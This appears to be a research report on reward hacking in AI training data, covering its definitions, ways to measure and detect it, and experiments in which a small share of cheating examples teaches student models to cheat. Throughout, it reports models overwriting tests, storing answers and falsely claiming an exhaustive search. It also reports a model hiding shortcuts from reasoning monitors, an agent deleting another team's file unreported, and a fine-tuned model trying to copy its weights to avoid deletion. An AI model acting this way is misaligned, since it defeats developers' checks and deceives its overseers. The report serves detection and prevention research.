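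*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) counts a model as hacking if its instructions or reasoning express a plan to use an exploit, such as taking the answer from a mark beside the correct option. By that standard, a program that stores the answers without comment wouldn't count. For evaluations, NIST, the US government's standards agency, instead considers whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, since that is enough to make the score misleading.

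In most training data, a false positive is a bad example whether or not the teacher meant to cheat. Intent matters more for the remedy, since a better teacher makes fewer honest errors but may be just as likely to exploit a weak test. Intent may also affect what the student learns. If the reasoning path includes a plan to fool the tests, SFT trains the student to reproduce the plan along with the program.

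Overfitting usually means that a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* treats it as an instance of Goodhart's law, but it differs from reward hacking because an overfitted model may have solved its training problems properly, while a hack fails the problem it was written for. The distinction is less clear when a model keeps patching a program until the visible tests pass or, in the extreme case, stores the answers in it.

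Some tests are almost impossible to pass honestly. *EvilGenie* (2025), a collection of 154 hard programming problems, includes a few whose tests accept only one of several valid outputs or contradict the instructions. In some of these, the expected output is arbitrary, so a program can hardly pass without storing the answers or changing the tests. An outcome filter would reject nearly every honest solution to such a problem and keep almost only hacks.

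Sycophancy means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy. It is reward hacking if the reward comes from people's approval, or from a model trained to predict that approval, and is higher for agreement than for truth. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* therefore classes sycophancy as misspecified-reward exploitation but not as task gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues include it in specification gaming.

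Scheming means that a model hides its aims from its developers to pursue them later. Reward hacking doesn't require a hidden aim, and o3 described its exploits openly in its code and reasoning. A scheming model might stop cheating so that its developers would keep it in use. METR is concerned that the two are linked in training, because a reward that favours cheating may also favour models that deceive their overseers.

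### Labelling a fixed dataset

Some of these definitions can't be used to label the examples in a finished dataset, because it contains no policy that is still improving its score. The definition by Skalse and colleagues can show that the filter was hackable, but not which examples exploited it.

The definition by Laidlaw and colleagues gives a surprising result if the teacher is the base policy and the filter is the optimisation. For a single problem with yes-or-no rewards, a positive correlation between the proxy and the true reward means that

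$$P(R=1\mid\tilde R=1)>P(R=1).$$

The kept attempts are therefore always better on average than the teacher's unfiltered ones, and filtering with a reasonable proxy can never count as reward hacking. In the earlier hard problem, filtering raises the share of good attempts from 5% to 62.5%, but the other 37.5% of the kept attempts are still false.

| Definition | Overwritten tests | Stored answers | Right answer, false steps | Can it label a single stored example? |
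|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | Yes | Yes | If the designer wanted sound steps | Yes, by judgement |
| Skalse and colleagues | Shows that the tests are hackable | Shows that the tests are hackable | Shows that the check is hackable, if steps count | No |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | If true reward falls below the base policy's | If true reward falls below the base policy's | The same, if steps count | No |
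| Proxy passed, true task failed | Yes | Yes | If steps count | Yes, with a better check |
| Misspecified-reward exploitation | If training rewarded it | If training rewarded it | If training rewarded it and steps count | Not without the training history |
| Task gaming | Yes | Yes | Only if the model faked the steps | Yes, by judgement |

The per-attempt rule suits a fixed dataset best, because it needs only the example, the original check and a better check. Researchers already label stored attempts by inspection. For example, *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) provides 517 attempts with labels drawn from 54 categories of exploit. A developer can use such labels to calculate a dataset's contamination rate, the share of its examples that contain a given fault. Buggy programs and programs that store the expected answers need separate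 rates, because both pass the tests without doing the task but only the stored answers demonstrate cheating.

A student that learns to cheat from these examples isn't exploiting a misspecified reward in the usual sense. If SFT rewards anything, it rewards reproducing the text, which the student does. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* acknowledges that one could assign an implicit reward to SFT, but considers this unnatural and too broad to be useful. If the student later stores the answers to a new problem, it is gaming that task, even though no reward taught it to do so.

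## How reward hacking is measured

To calculate a contamination rate, a developer has to find the hacks and choose what to divide their number by. That choice is easy to overlook, but it can change the rate a great deal.

### What the hacks are a share of

Suppose a teacher writes 100 programs and 60 pass the visible tests. A careful review confirms that 15 of the 60 are hacks, for instance because they store the expected outputs. The hack rate is then

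$$\frac{15}{100}=15\%\ \text{of all programs, or}\quad\frac{15}{60}=25\%\ \text{of those that pass}.$$

The teacher cheats successfully 15% of the time, but 25% of the data that an outcome filter would keep is contaminated. The gap between these rates widens on hard problems, where fewer programs pass.

Published figures often use all attempts as the denominator. The post *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* does so for GSO, a benchmark in which agents make existing software run faster. On average, 30% of a model's solutions were hacks, and 18% of all attempts were hacks that passed the benchmark's correctness tests. If half of all attempts passed the tests, 36% of the passing solutions would be hacks.

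The measured rate of reward hacking also depends on whether researchers count attempts or problems. If a model has an independent 5% chance of cheating on each attempt and gets ten attempts at each problem, it will cheat at least once on about 40% of problems.

### Comparing the proxy with the true reward

The most direct way to find hacks is to score every attempt with both the proxy and the true reward and count those that pass only the proxy, as *Countdown-Code* does.

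Researchers can also create the flaw themselves. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* altered a maths checker to accept any negative number as well as the right answer, and a code checker to accept any program containing the word "else". Some models learned to reason normally about a maths problem and then put a minus sign in front of the result. Rescoring the responses with the unaltered checker exposed these hacks. This method identifies hacks reliably, but it requires knowing the loophole, and a developer who knew of one in a real checker would probably close it.

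*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants hacks in an existing benchmark of command-line tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This avoids the need for human readers or model judges, but the program would miss an agent that cheats in some other way. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) uses more natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or inferring the answer from nearby metadata. Thaman tested 13 frontier models, and at least one Claude model never took a shortcut.

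### Hidden tests

For code, tests hidden from the model are an easy substitute for the true reward. A program that stores the answers for the visible maps will usually fail on a new map, but so will an honest program with a bug. If 5 of the 45 honest programs in the example above had bugs that the visible tests missed, hidden tests could reject 20 of the 60 passing programs, and a developer who counted all 20 as hacks would report a rate of 33% instead of 25%.

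Hidden tests can also miss hacks. For example, a program may contain a working search and a special case for one visible test it would otherwise fail. It passes the hidden tests as long as none of them triggers the special case.

*EvilGenie* compared three methods, hidden tests, a model judge and a detector for edits to the test files, and checked them all against human review. The judge recognised clear cases very well, and adding hidden tests helped only minimally. Detecting edits is simple and catches overwritten tests, but it can't catch stored answers because they don't change the test files.

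### Tasks with no honest solution

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes the tests contradict the task, which removes the need to tell hacks from bugs. In the towns-and-roads problem, for example, a test could require the answer 4 for a map on which the shortest route has 3 roads. Under the instructions, the model must follow the task description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is wrong. A model can pass only by violating these instructions, so its pass rate is its cheating rate.

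The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests for 103 hard programming problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 repairs to real software from SWE-bench. It made two versions, one with a single expected output changed and one with an added test that contradicted an existing test. The models being tested could submit up to ten times and were told after each attempt which tests had failed.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with a changed output and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On LiveCodeBench tasks with a changed output, it cheated on only 2.9%, or three problems. Faulty alterations could explain a rate that low. On SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues removed 8.8% of the changed-output tasks and 3.4% of the contradictory ones because the original repair, or no repair at all, still passed. They couldn't run the same check on LiveCodeBench because they had no standard solutions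 for it.

Some models edited the tests. Others wrote programs that recognised a test and returned the expected output. Others wrote programs that counted how often they had been called, so that the same input could give two different outputs. A few redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded. The Claude models mostly edited tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods.

The rates depended heavily on the instructions and the setting.

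| Tasks with contradictory tests | Change in the setting | GPT-5's cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | From a loose prompt to the strictest | 92% to 1% |
| SWE-bench | From a loose prompt to a strict one | 66% to 54% |
| SWE-bench | Adding an option to stop and ask for a human | 54% to 9% |

On LiveCodeBench, the choice of prompt did not significantly affect the models' performance on the original problems. So a developer who generates data with a loose prompt could get far more hacks without noticing a change in the pass rate on sound tests.

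A model's measured hack rate also depends on the setting, including what agents have seen others do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated before they could see any teammates' work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no shared work, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing.

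Impossible tasks show what a model does when it can't succeed honestly, which may not predict how often it cheats when an honest solution is possible. Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks than on those of harder ones. The method also can't identify cheating in data that a teacher model has already written for ordinary problems.

### Model judges

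Developers usually label existing data by asking a language model to read each program, along with the reasoning if they have it. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that GPT-4o detected reward hacking much better when it could read an agent's reasoning than when it saw only the agent's actions and outputs.

Language models are worse at detecting cheating in complicated software. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models judge successful attempts at impossible tasks, all of which were known to involve cheating. The judges caught 86–89% of these attempts on LiveCodeBench. On SWE-bench, where the software is more complicated, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57–65%. In one attempt that Opus 4 missed, the task was to replace outdated names for two database settings, but the altered test expected the old name to take priority. The model being judged gave the old name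 priority in its code and justified this as backward compatibility, which Opus 4 accepted.

Hacks are easier to detect when attempts are compared. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, GPT-5.2 detected 45% of hacks when it judged attempts one at a time and 63% when it looked for the odd ones out in a group. Models find it much harder to recognise a hack from its meaning in context than from its form. Detection also depended on the size of the group and the ratio of honest attempts to hacks. This complicates measurement, because the developer is trying to find out that ratio.

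**How a judge's errors distort the rate.** Let $p$ be the true hack rate, $a$ the share of hacks that the judge catches, and $b$ the share of honest programs that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is

$$m=ap+b(1-p).$$

The table shows the result for two judges that wrongly flag 2% of honest programs.

| True hack rate | Measured, if the judge catches 90% | Share of its flags that are wrong | Measured, if the judge catches 50% | Share of its flags that are wrong |
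|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 69% | 2.5% | 80% |
| 5% | 6.4% | 30% | 4.4% | 43% |
| 30% | 28.4% | 5% | 16.4% | 9% |

When hacks are rare, even the better judge nearly triples the rate and most of its flags are wrong. When hacks are common, both judges understate the rate. If the developer knows $a$ and $b$, the true rate is

$$p=\frac{m-b}{a-b}.$$

But for rare hacks the correction is very sensitive to $b$. With $a=90\%$ and a measured rate of 2.9%, the true rate is about 1% if $b$ is 2%, but about 0.4% if $b$ is 2.5%. Estimating $b$ to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 programs known to contain no reward hacks.

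Measuring a judge's false alarms requires programs known not to cheat, and these are hard to collect. Zhong and colleagues tested their judges on successful attempts at the ordinary benchmarks, where cheating should have been unnecessary. They read some of the flagged attempts and found that most were real cheats, so the flag rate was only an upper bound on the judges' false alarm rate.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) repeatedly revised its judge to reduce false alarms, and used cheats that people had identified to estimate how many the judge missed. AISI treats the resulting rates of cheating as lower bounds. This is reasonable if missed cheats outnumber the remaining false alarms, which becomes less likely as cheating becomes rarer.

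Even so, in the example of 60 passing programs, a judge that caught only 60% of the 15 hacks and raised no false alarms would lower the contamination rate from 25% to 12%.

### The effort test

A judge that reads the reasoning can miss a hack if the reasoning looks sound. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* describes a test that doesn't rely on the content of the reasoning. The paper assumes that exploiting a loophole takes less work than solving the problem, so a cheating model should be able to give its answer early in its reasoning.

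Like Yu and colleagues, the researchers cut the reasoning short at several points and make the model answer, but they record the average proxy reward. For maths, they sample five answers at each point. If $u$ is the fraction of the reasoning that the model has written, the score is the area under the curve,

$$\int_0^1 \mathbb{E}[\tilde R(u)]\,du.$$

Suppose a prompt for the maths problem accidentally contains the answer, 130, as a problem number. A model that copies it might earn average rewards of 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1 and 1 with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its reasoning, for a score of about 0.95. A model that has to count the multiples might earn 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1 at the same points, for a score of about 0.28. The test flags a response if its score is higher than the average for the same model before reinforcement learning.

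In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to use leaked answers. In maths, the effort test detected this with an F1 of nearly 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for model judges that read the reasoning. In code, the effort test scored 0.6 and the judges less than 0.1. The judges were Qwen2.5 models from 2024, so the gap may be smaller with current judges. The effort test also detected the models that added minus signs, because their early answers were already negative.

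The test can mistake honest responses for hacks and can miss real hacks. A model may be able to answer an easy problem without written reasoning, even when it isn't using a loophole. Yu and colleagues found that during ordinary training on puzzles, written reasoning often stopped contributing to the answer, and the test could flag such responses as hacks. An elaborate hack, such as a program that counts its own calls, could require as much reasoning as an honest solution and so go undetected. The test could not be used on one small model, because the model learned to exploit the "else" loophole without writing any reasoning. The test also requires interrupting the teacher's reasoning, which a developer can't do with only a finished dataset.

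### Gradient fingerprints

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, look at how each response would change the model if the model trained on it. This change is the gradient of the SFT loss. Computing it for every parameter would be expensive, so they choose the five layers that change the model's internal representation most and add a small set of adjustable parameters $\phi$ to them. For a prompt $x$ and response $y$, the fingerprint is

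$$F(x,y)=\text{Norm}\big(M\,\nabla_\phi\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\big),$$

where $M$ is a fixed random matrix that compresses the gradient and Norm scales the result to length 1.

An algorithm sorts the fingerprints into two clusters. A strong language model, standing in for a human expert, reads the 16 responses nearest the centre of each cluster and decides which cluster contains the hacks. If $d_h$ and $d_s$ are a response's squared distances from the centres of the hacking and sound clusters, its score is

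$$S=\frac{e^{-d_h}}{e^{-d_h}+e^{-d_s}}.$$

A response with $d_h=0.5$ and $d_s=1.5$ scores 0.73, so it probably belongs with the hacks.

On code with leaked solutions, the method's F1 was around 80%, compared with 60% for the effort test and 10% for a model judge. On multiple-choice logic questions, the three scores were about 80%, 60% and 40%. For the logic questions, a "hack" meant a correct answer with unsound reasoning, and GPT-5 supplied the labels, so the scores partly measure agreement with GPT-5. Fine-tuning on examples chosen using the fingerprints reduced hacking and improved performance on the true task.

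The method became less accurate once more than 90% of the responses were hacks, because the clustering algorithm tends to produce groups of similar size. Wang, Pham and colleagues consider this unimportant because they aim to catch hacking early. But the same tendency should also make the method less accurate when hacks are very rare. If only 1% of the responses are hacks, both clusters might consist almost entirely of honest work.

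The interpretability company Goodfire looks at a model's internal activity as the model writes, rather than at gradients. Its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and probes that can detect it in real time. Both this method and the gradient-based one need access to a model's internals.

### Frontier models in late 2026

The newest comparison of leading models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety company Gray Swan. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 private scenarios, and had results for 20 models in early December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The figures below for the Claude models and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's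 *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash appears in both Faisal's and InternetUA's reports.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
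| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating rates differ widely between developers, so a capable model evidently need not cheat often. Small differences among the models that cheat least are less meaningful, because an average of about 4% could come from a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24, or from a model that occasionally cheats in all 25.

The tracker also covers behavior other than exploiting flaws in tests. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A developer therefore can't use the figures to determine what share of a model's passing programs would be hacks.

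A low rate can also leave out the most serious cases. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goodfire says the agents were trying to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. Rogero reviewed the evidence in September, before the newest models came out, and concluded that models increasingly cheat on tests.

A model might also behave well in a test because it expects the grader to reward good behavior. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models, studied this tendency and call it reward-seeking. It differs from reward hacking because a model can hack a reward without considering what the grader wants, for example by skipping difficult tests out of habit, and a reward-seeking model may have no need to cheat.

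Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a compact way of writing lists in Python while the developer prefers ordinary loops. The other learned the reverse. The grader gap is

$$\text{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f),$$

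where $\text{rate}_f$ is how often the model uses the compact form $f$, and $G$ and $D$ show what the grader and the developer prefer. If the first copy uses the compact form 90% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 70 points. A model that simply likes the compact form would use it equally often in both copies and have a gap of zero.

They applied this to checkpoints from an OpenAI o3 training run that had no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed near zero. In another experiment, the model had promised not to use a forbidden tool that it needed for its task. What the model believed the grader rewarded had a much larger effect on whether it kept its promise at the late checkpoint than at the early one.

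To validate the measure, they tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. A second reward-hacking model, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less, which matched Redwood's view that this model had learned hacking less deeply.

The o3 results show why a low hack rate is weaker evidence than it seems when a model can recognise the test. Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeker may score well on safety evaluations and behave differently when it thinks nobody is grading it. The results don't show how reward-seeking the models in the table are, because o3 is an older model and the checkpoints came before safety training.

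### The Google case

In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally affected the model's written reasoning, and analysed the run to estimate how training affects written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*.

The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, but features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where Google hid the reasoning from the grading process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This comparison suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, though it rests on two small runs.

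The figures show that measures based on a model's reasoning can be badly misleading. Suppose the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the suspicious features. For every 100 hacks at the start, 89 would be openly discussed and 11 silent. By the end there would be 126, with 80 openly discussed and 46 silent. A judge that caught only the open ones would report a 10% decline, and a count of hack-related words would suggest a 61% decline, even though hacking had increased and silent hacks had quadrupled.

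Filtering a dataset by its reasoning has a similar effect. Removing every example that openly discusses a shortcut would remove the 80 open hacks and keep the 46 silent ones. The contamination rate would fall, but the remaining hacks would all have innocent-looking reasoning, so a judge that read the reasoning would label the data clean.

Judges that read a model's written reasoning may be becoming less reliable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening in AISI's tests of unreleased models. Hidden tests, planted hacks and impossible tasks don't depend on what a model writes about its plans, so they can show whether a lower hacking rate from a reasoning-based judge means that the model hacks less or only that it writes about hacking less.

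## How a few cheating examples teach a student to cheat

*Countdown-Code*, the number puzzle in which a model can edit its own test, most clearly measures what a student learns from hacks in its training data. The researchers collected a teacher's solutions and applied an ordinary outcome filter. They found that about one in 80 of the remaining examples was a hack, although they had not planted any cheating in the data.

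### From 187 hacks to a cheating student

The model returns two files. One contains the numbers, the target and the model's answer, and the other contains the test. An honest answer uses every number exactly once. During training, the model received the proxy reward and a small reward for correct formatting. The researchers used the true reward only to measure the results.

The teacher, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote about 16,000 solutions with summaries of its reasoning, and 15,599 passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 187, were hacks. When o4-mini couldn't find an answer, it occasionally rewrote the test to always report success.

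The students were eight Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In the first set of runs, they went straight to reinforcement learning on new puzzles. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack, and the other six got better at the puzzle. In the second set, they first trained on the 15,599 solutions, going through them five times.

After SFT, the models still hacked almost none of the puzzles, but reinforcement learning changed this within 100 updates. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, which had not hacked in the first set of runs, hacked 80% to 90% of the puzzles at their peaks during training. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B hacked 96.3% of the puzzles when it always chose the most probable token, and 85.0% with ordinary random sampling. Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B stayed below 20%, and Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero. The researchers suspect that differences in the models' earlier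 training explain the low rates, but didn't test this.

A developer who tested Qwen2.5-7B on these puzzles between SFT and reinforcement learning would have found almost nothing wrong. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) lists this result among reports that reinforcement learning amplifies cheating, but also cites a study that reports that cheating is inherited instead.

The true reward of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B also fell as they began to hack, which means they were cheating on puzzles that they had been able to solve.

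These two sets of runs don't prove that the hacks were responsible, because SFT also exposed the students to more than 15,000 honest solutions in o4-mini's style. The researchers therefore removed the hacks, which made up a little over 1% of the data, and repeated both stages with Qwen2.5-7B. Hacking stayed near zero throughout and the true reward rose to about 0.78, so the hacks were responsible, at least for this model.

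### The student copies the teacher's method

One puzzle asks for 57 from the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10. After SFT and reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B tried a few combinations, wrote that an exhaustive search had found no solution, and replaced the test with a function that always reports success. There had been no exhaustive search, and the puzzle has a solution:

$$83-\frac{96}{6}-10=57.$$

The response therefore contains both faults that get past an outcome filter, a hack and a false statement that justifies it. It also resembles a summary of o4-mini's reasoning, with small headings and remarks about what the user wants.

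On the same puzzle, Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, calculated 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 = 175 and changed the target from 57 to 175. All of its hacks changed the target, and none altered the test file. In contrast, nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B's hacks overwrote the test, as o4-mini's had.

The researchers conclude that SFT taught a particular way of cheating as well as a tendency to cheat. This is plausible, but the models compared differ in size, and the smaller one might have cheated mostly by moving the target anyway.

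### How much contamination is enough

According to the paper's abstract, as little as 1% contamination is sufficient. The lowest nonzero share the researchers tested was the 1.2% in the original data, so a smaller share might also be enough. However, not every model cheated heavily at 1.2%.

To test whether the resistant models had seen too few hacks, the researchers built training sets of exactly 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. They trained three small students on each set and then applied reinforcement learning.

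| Student | Hacking rate with 5% hacks in the data | With 10% or 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | about 80% | about 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | about 40% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | about 19% | 45–52% |

All three students started hacking later with 5% contamination than with the larger shares. In the Qwen models, more contamination also led to more hacking.

The researchers attribute this to the share of hacks in the dataset, in contrast to earlier work on deliberate data poisoning, where a fixed number of bad examples was enough whatever the dataset's size. But their test can't separate the effect of share from the effect of number, because every set had 2,000 examples, so 5%, 10% and 20% meant 100, 200 and 400 hacks. The original data had only about 187 hacks, so the sets with 200 and 400 must have contained repeats or additional examples.

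In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B's cheating rate stayed below 20% after training on about 187 hacks among 15,599 examples. In the other, it reached about 80% after training on 100 hacks among 2,000 examples. Fewer hacks led to more cheating, which suggests that their share of the training data matters more than their number. The larger set may instead have taught the model to solve more puzzles honestly, leaving fewer that it could pass only by cheating.

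Honest examples may protect a model from learning to cheat, even when some hacks are mixed in. Qwen2.5-3B hacked about 60% of the time after reinforcement learning alone and less often after SFT on data with 5%, 10% or 20% hacks, though the runs may also differ in other ways.

Students can pick up a shortcut from SFT alone. In *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026), the teacher saw the correct diagnosis while it wrote its reasoning, and sometimes referred to it with phrases such as "ground truth is X". The student had no access to the diagnosis at test time, but it wrote such phrases in about a third of 2,000 cases. A second student, trained with these examples filtered out, did so in three cases. Only the second student was significantly more accurate than the teacher.

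### Cheating on other programming problems

*Countdown-Code* also tested its students on HumanEval, the set of short programming exercises. The students saw up to three tests for each problem, and the rest were hidden. A small OpenAI model, gpt-5-nano, then looked for programs that copied values from the visible tests or returned a fixed answer. The hacking rate is the share of such programs among those that passed the visible tests.

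Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose from 3% before any training to 38% after SFT and reinforcement learning on the number puzzle. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's rate rose from 4% to 41%. Qwen3-8B's rate was 3% after SFT and 17% after reinforcement learning. On LeetCodeDataset, a set of harder problems, the three models ended between 10% and 14%.

In one HumanEval exercise, the program must return the largest number that divides $n$ and is smaller than $n$. The visible tests used 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1. Qwen2.5-7B wrote a program that always returns 1, with a comment that it was overriding the implementation to make the test pass.

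The researchers infer that the students had acquired a general disposition to exploit tests, because the students had learned to overwrite a test but now stored answers instead. However, gpt-5-nano checked only for stored and fixed answers, so these rates don't measure whether the students also edited the test files. Its labels matched those of human annotators in 75% to 96% of HumanEval cases, depending on the model. A rate of 3% is therefore quite uncertain, though a rise to 38% is harder to explain by labelling errors.

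### Four remedies and what they cost

The researchers tried four remedies on Qwen2.5-7B, the student most prone to hacking. All four brought hacking below 20%, but their effects on honest performance differed greatly.

| Remedy | Effect on solving the puzzle | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Remove hacks before SFT | True reward reaches about 0.78, the best result | A reliable check of every example, once |
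| Reduce the reward for hacks | True reward recovers and keeps improving | A detector that runs throughout reinforcement learning |
| Forbid changes to the test in the prompt | True reward settles near 40% with a mild prompt and falls to zero with a strict one | Only the prompt |
| Say in the training prompt that the loophole exists and how to use it | True reward falls early and partly recovers | Knowledge of the loophole |

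Prompts that forbid cheating are the easiest remedy to apply, and they suppressed hacking faster than the penalties did, but they severely damaged the student's performance. When Zhong and colleagues tested GPT-5, by contrast, a strict prompt almost eliminated cheating on short programming problems without significantly reducing performance on sound ones. A prompt that works on a finished model may therefore be a poor choice when training a small one.

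The penalty subtracts an amount $p$ from the reward for a hack:

$$R=\begin{cases}1 & \text{for an honest solution}\\ 1-p & \text{for a hack}\\ 0 & \text{for a failed attempt.}\end{cases}$$

The researchers tried penalties of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, and the larger ones worked better. Even with the largest penalty, a hack earns more than an honest failure. If the student solves a puzzle with probability $s$, an honest attempt earns $s$ on average, so under a penalty $p$ cheating earns more when $s<1-p$. With $p=0.75$, this is true of puzzles that the student solves less than a quarter of the time. Increasing the penalty also reduced hacking on other problems, from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCodeDataset.

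Inoculation prompting, which means telling the model about the loophole, made it hack nearly every puzzle during training. When the researchers left the instruction out at test time, hacking almost disappeared in both Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. Honest performance suffered, which is unsurprising because a model that cheats on nearly every training puzzle gets little practice at solving them.

Cleaning the data works best here partly because the hacks are so easy to find. The arithmetic is exact, and every hack changes one of the two files in a way that a simple comparison can detect. Stored answers in ordinary code can't be detected this way, so a filter would miss some hacks. The experiment didn't test how many hacks a filter could miss before the student began to cheat.

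### Training on deliberate demonstrations

Other researchers create cheating examples deliberately, which shows what a student can learn from them but not how often they occur by accident. For *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues assembled 1,073 short conversations covering 35 harmless tasks. In each, a user asks for something such as a poem, an email or a simple function, and explains how they will score it. The assistant then produces poor work that scores well, for example by filling an email with the polite phrases that the user plans to count. GPT-4o wrote the conversations, and a GPT-4o judge removed any with harmful or dishonest content.

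After SFT on these conversations, models exploited scoring rules they had not seen before. They chose graders who were likely to overlook poor work, and when asked to write their own reward function, they wrote one that gave the maximum score. GPT-4.1 also tried to cheat in 94% of chess games against a program, although nobody had told it to. But when the prompt explicitly asked for a hack, its success rate fell from 27% before the training to 8% after it. A control model trained on similar conversations without hacks had the same difficulty, so the short format of the data probably caused it.

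More surprisingly, GPT-4.1 sometimes gave harmful answers that had nothing to do with scoring. It said that AIs should rule over humans, and it tried to copy its weights to avoid deletion. It did this less often than models trained on insecure code or harmful medical advice. Training on the coding tasks alone didn't cause such answers, which is mildly reassuring about hacks in code-only datasets. Taylor and colleagues also found that a minority of cheating examples can be enough, since mixing in many ordinary conversations didn't remove the cheating or the harmful answers.

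However, the users in these demonstrations state the scoring rule, so it is unclear what a student would learn from them. It could learn to treat a stated rule as the real instruction rather than to deceive a grader.

Another experiment avoided this ambiguity by stating in every prompt that the hack was forbidden. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on about 750 tasks with high-scoring responses. These responses cheated where cheating was possible, but did only minor harm. The researchers tested the model on tasks where a high score required serious harm. In one, an AI pilots a drone through a burnt-out warehouse and earns a point for every hot spot it finds. It can score more by setting fire to the stock with a welding torch and deleting the torch from the flight log. On serious-harm tasks where the model also had to avoid detection, successful hacking rose from 28% to 78%.

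When the training tasks had no oversight to evade, hacking on the supervised tasks still rose from 23% to 50%. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini showed almost no change in that test. To get past the safety filter of OpenAI's fine-tuning service, the researchers added about 10,000 simple sums to the training data. The cheating responses therefore made up at most 7% of the examples, though the sums are so short and so different that they may have diluted them very little.

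The tasks are unusually suggestive because the model can read in them that it is in training and exactly how the reward works. A language model wrote all the tasks, and the training and test tasks have the same structure. When people checked 50 of them, 22 of the 25 meant to be hackable worked as intended, as did 16 of the 25 meant not to be hackable.

Models differ in how readily they learn from such demonstrations. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* fine-tuned several models on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit in code, then tested them on 13 other kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3-32B each found about 35% of them. When it didn't, the GPT-OSS models still cheated in about 25% of cases, but Qwen3-32B did so in less than 5%. Since the two models were about equally able to cheat, they differed in how inclined they were to do it unasked.

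EleutherAI had earlier tried to use reinforcement learning alone to teach Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to hack. The models learned very slowly unless the prompt told them to look for exploits, and some of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs. Yet Qwen3-8B hacked readily in *Countdown-Code* after SFT on data containing 1.2% hacks. The most likely reason is that the loophole available during reinforcement learning was the same one the SFT data had demonstrated, while EleutherAI's fine-tuned models faced new loopholes.

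### From small models to production

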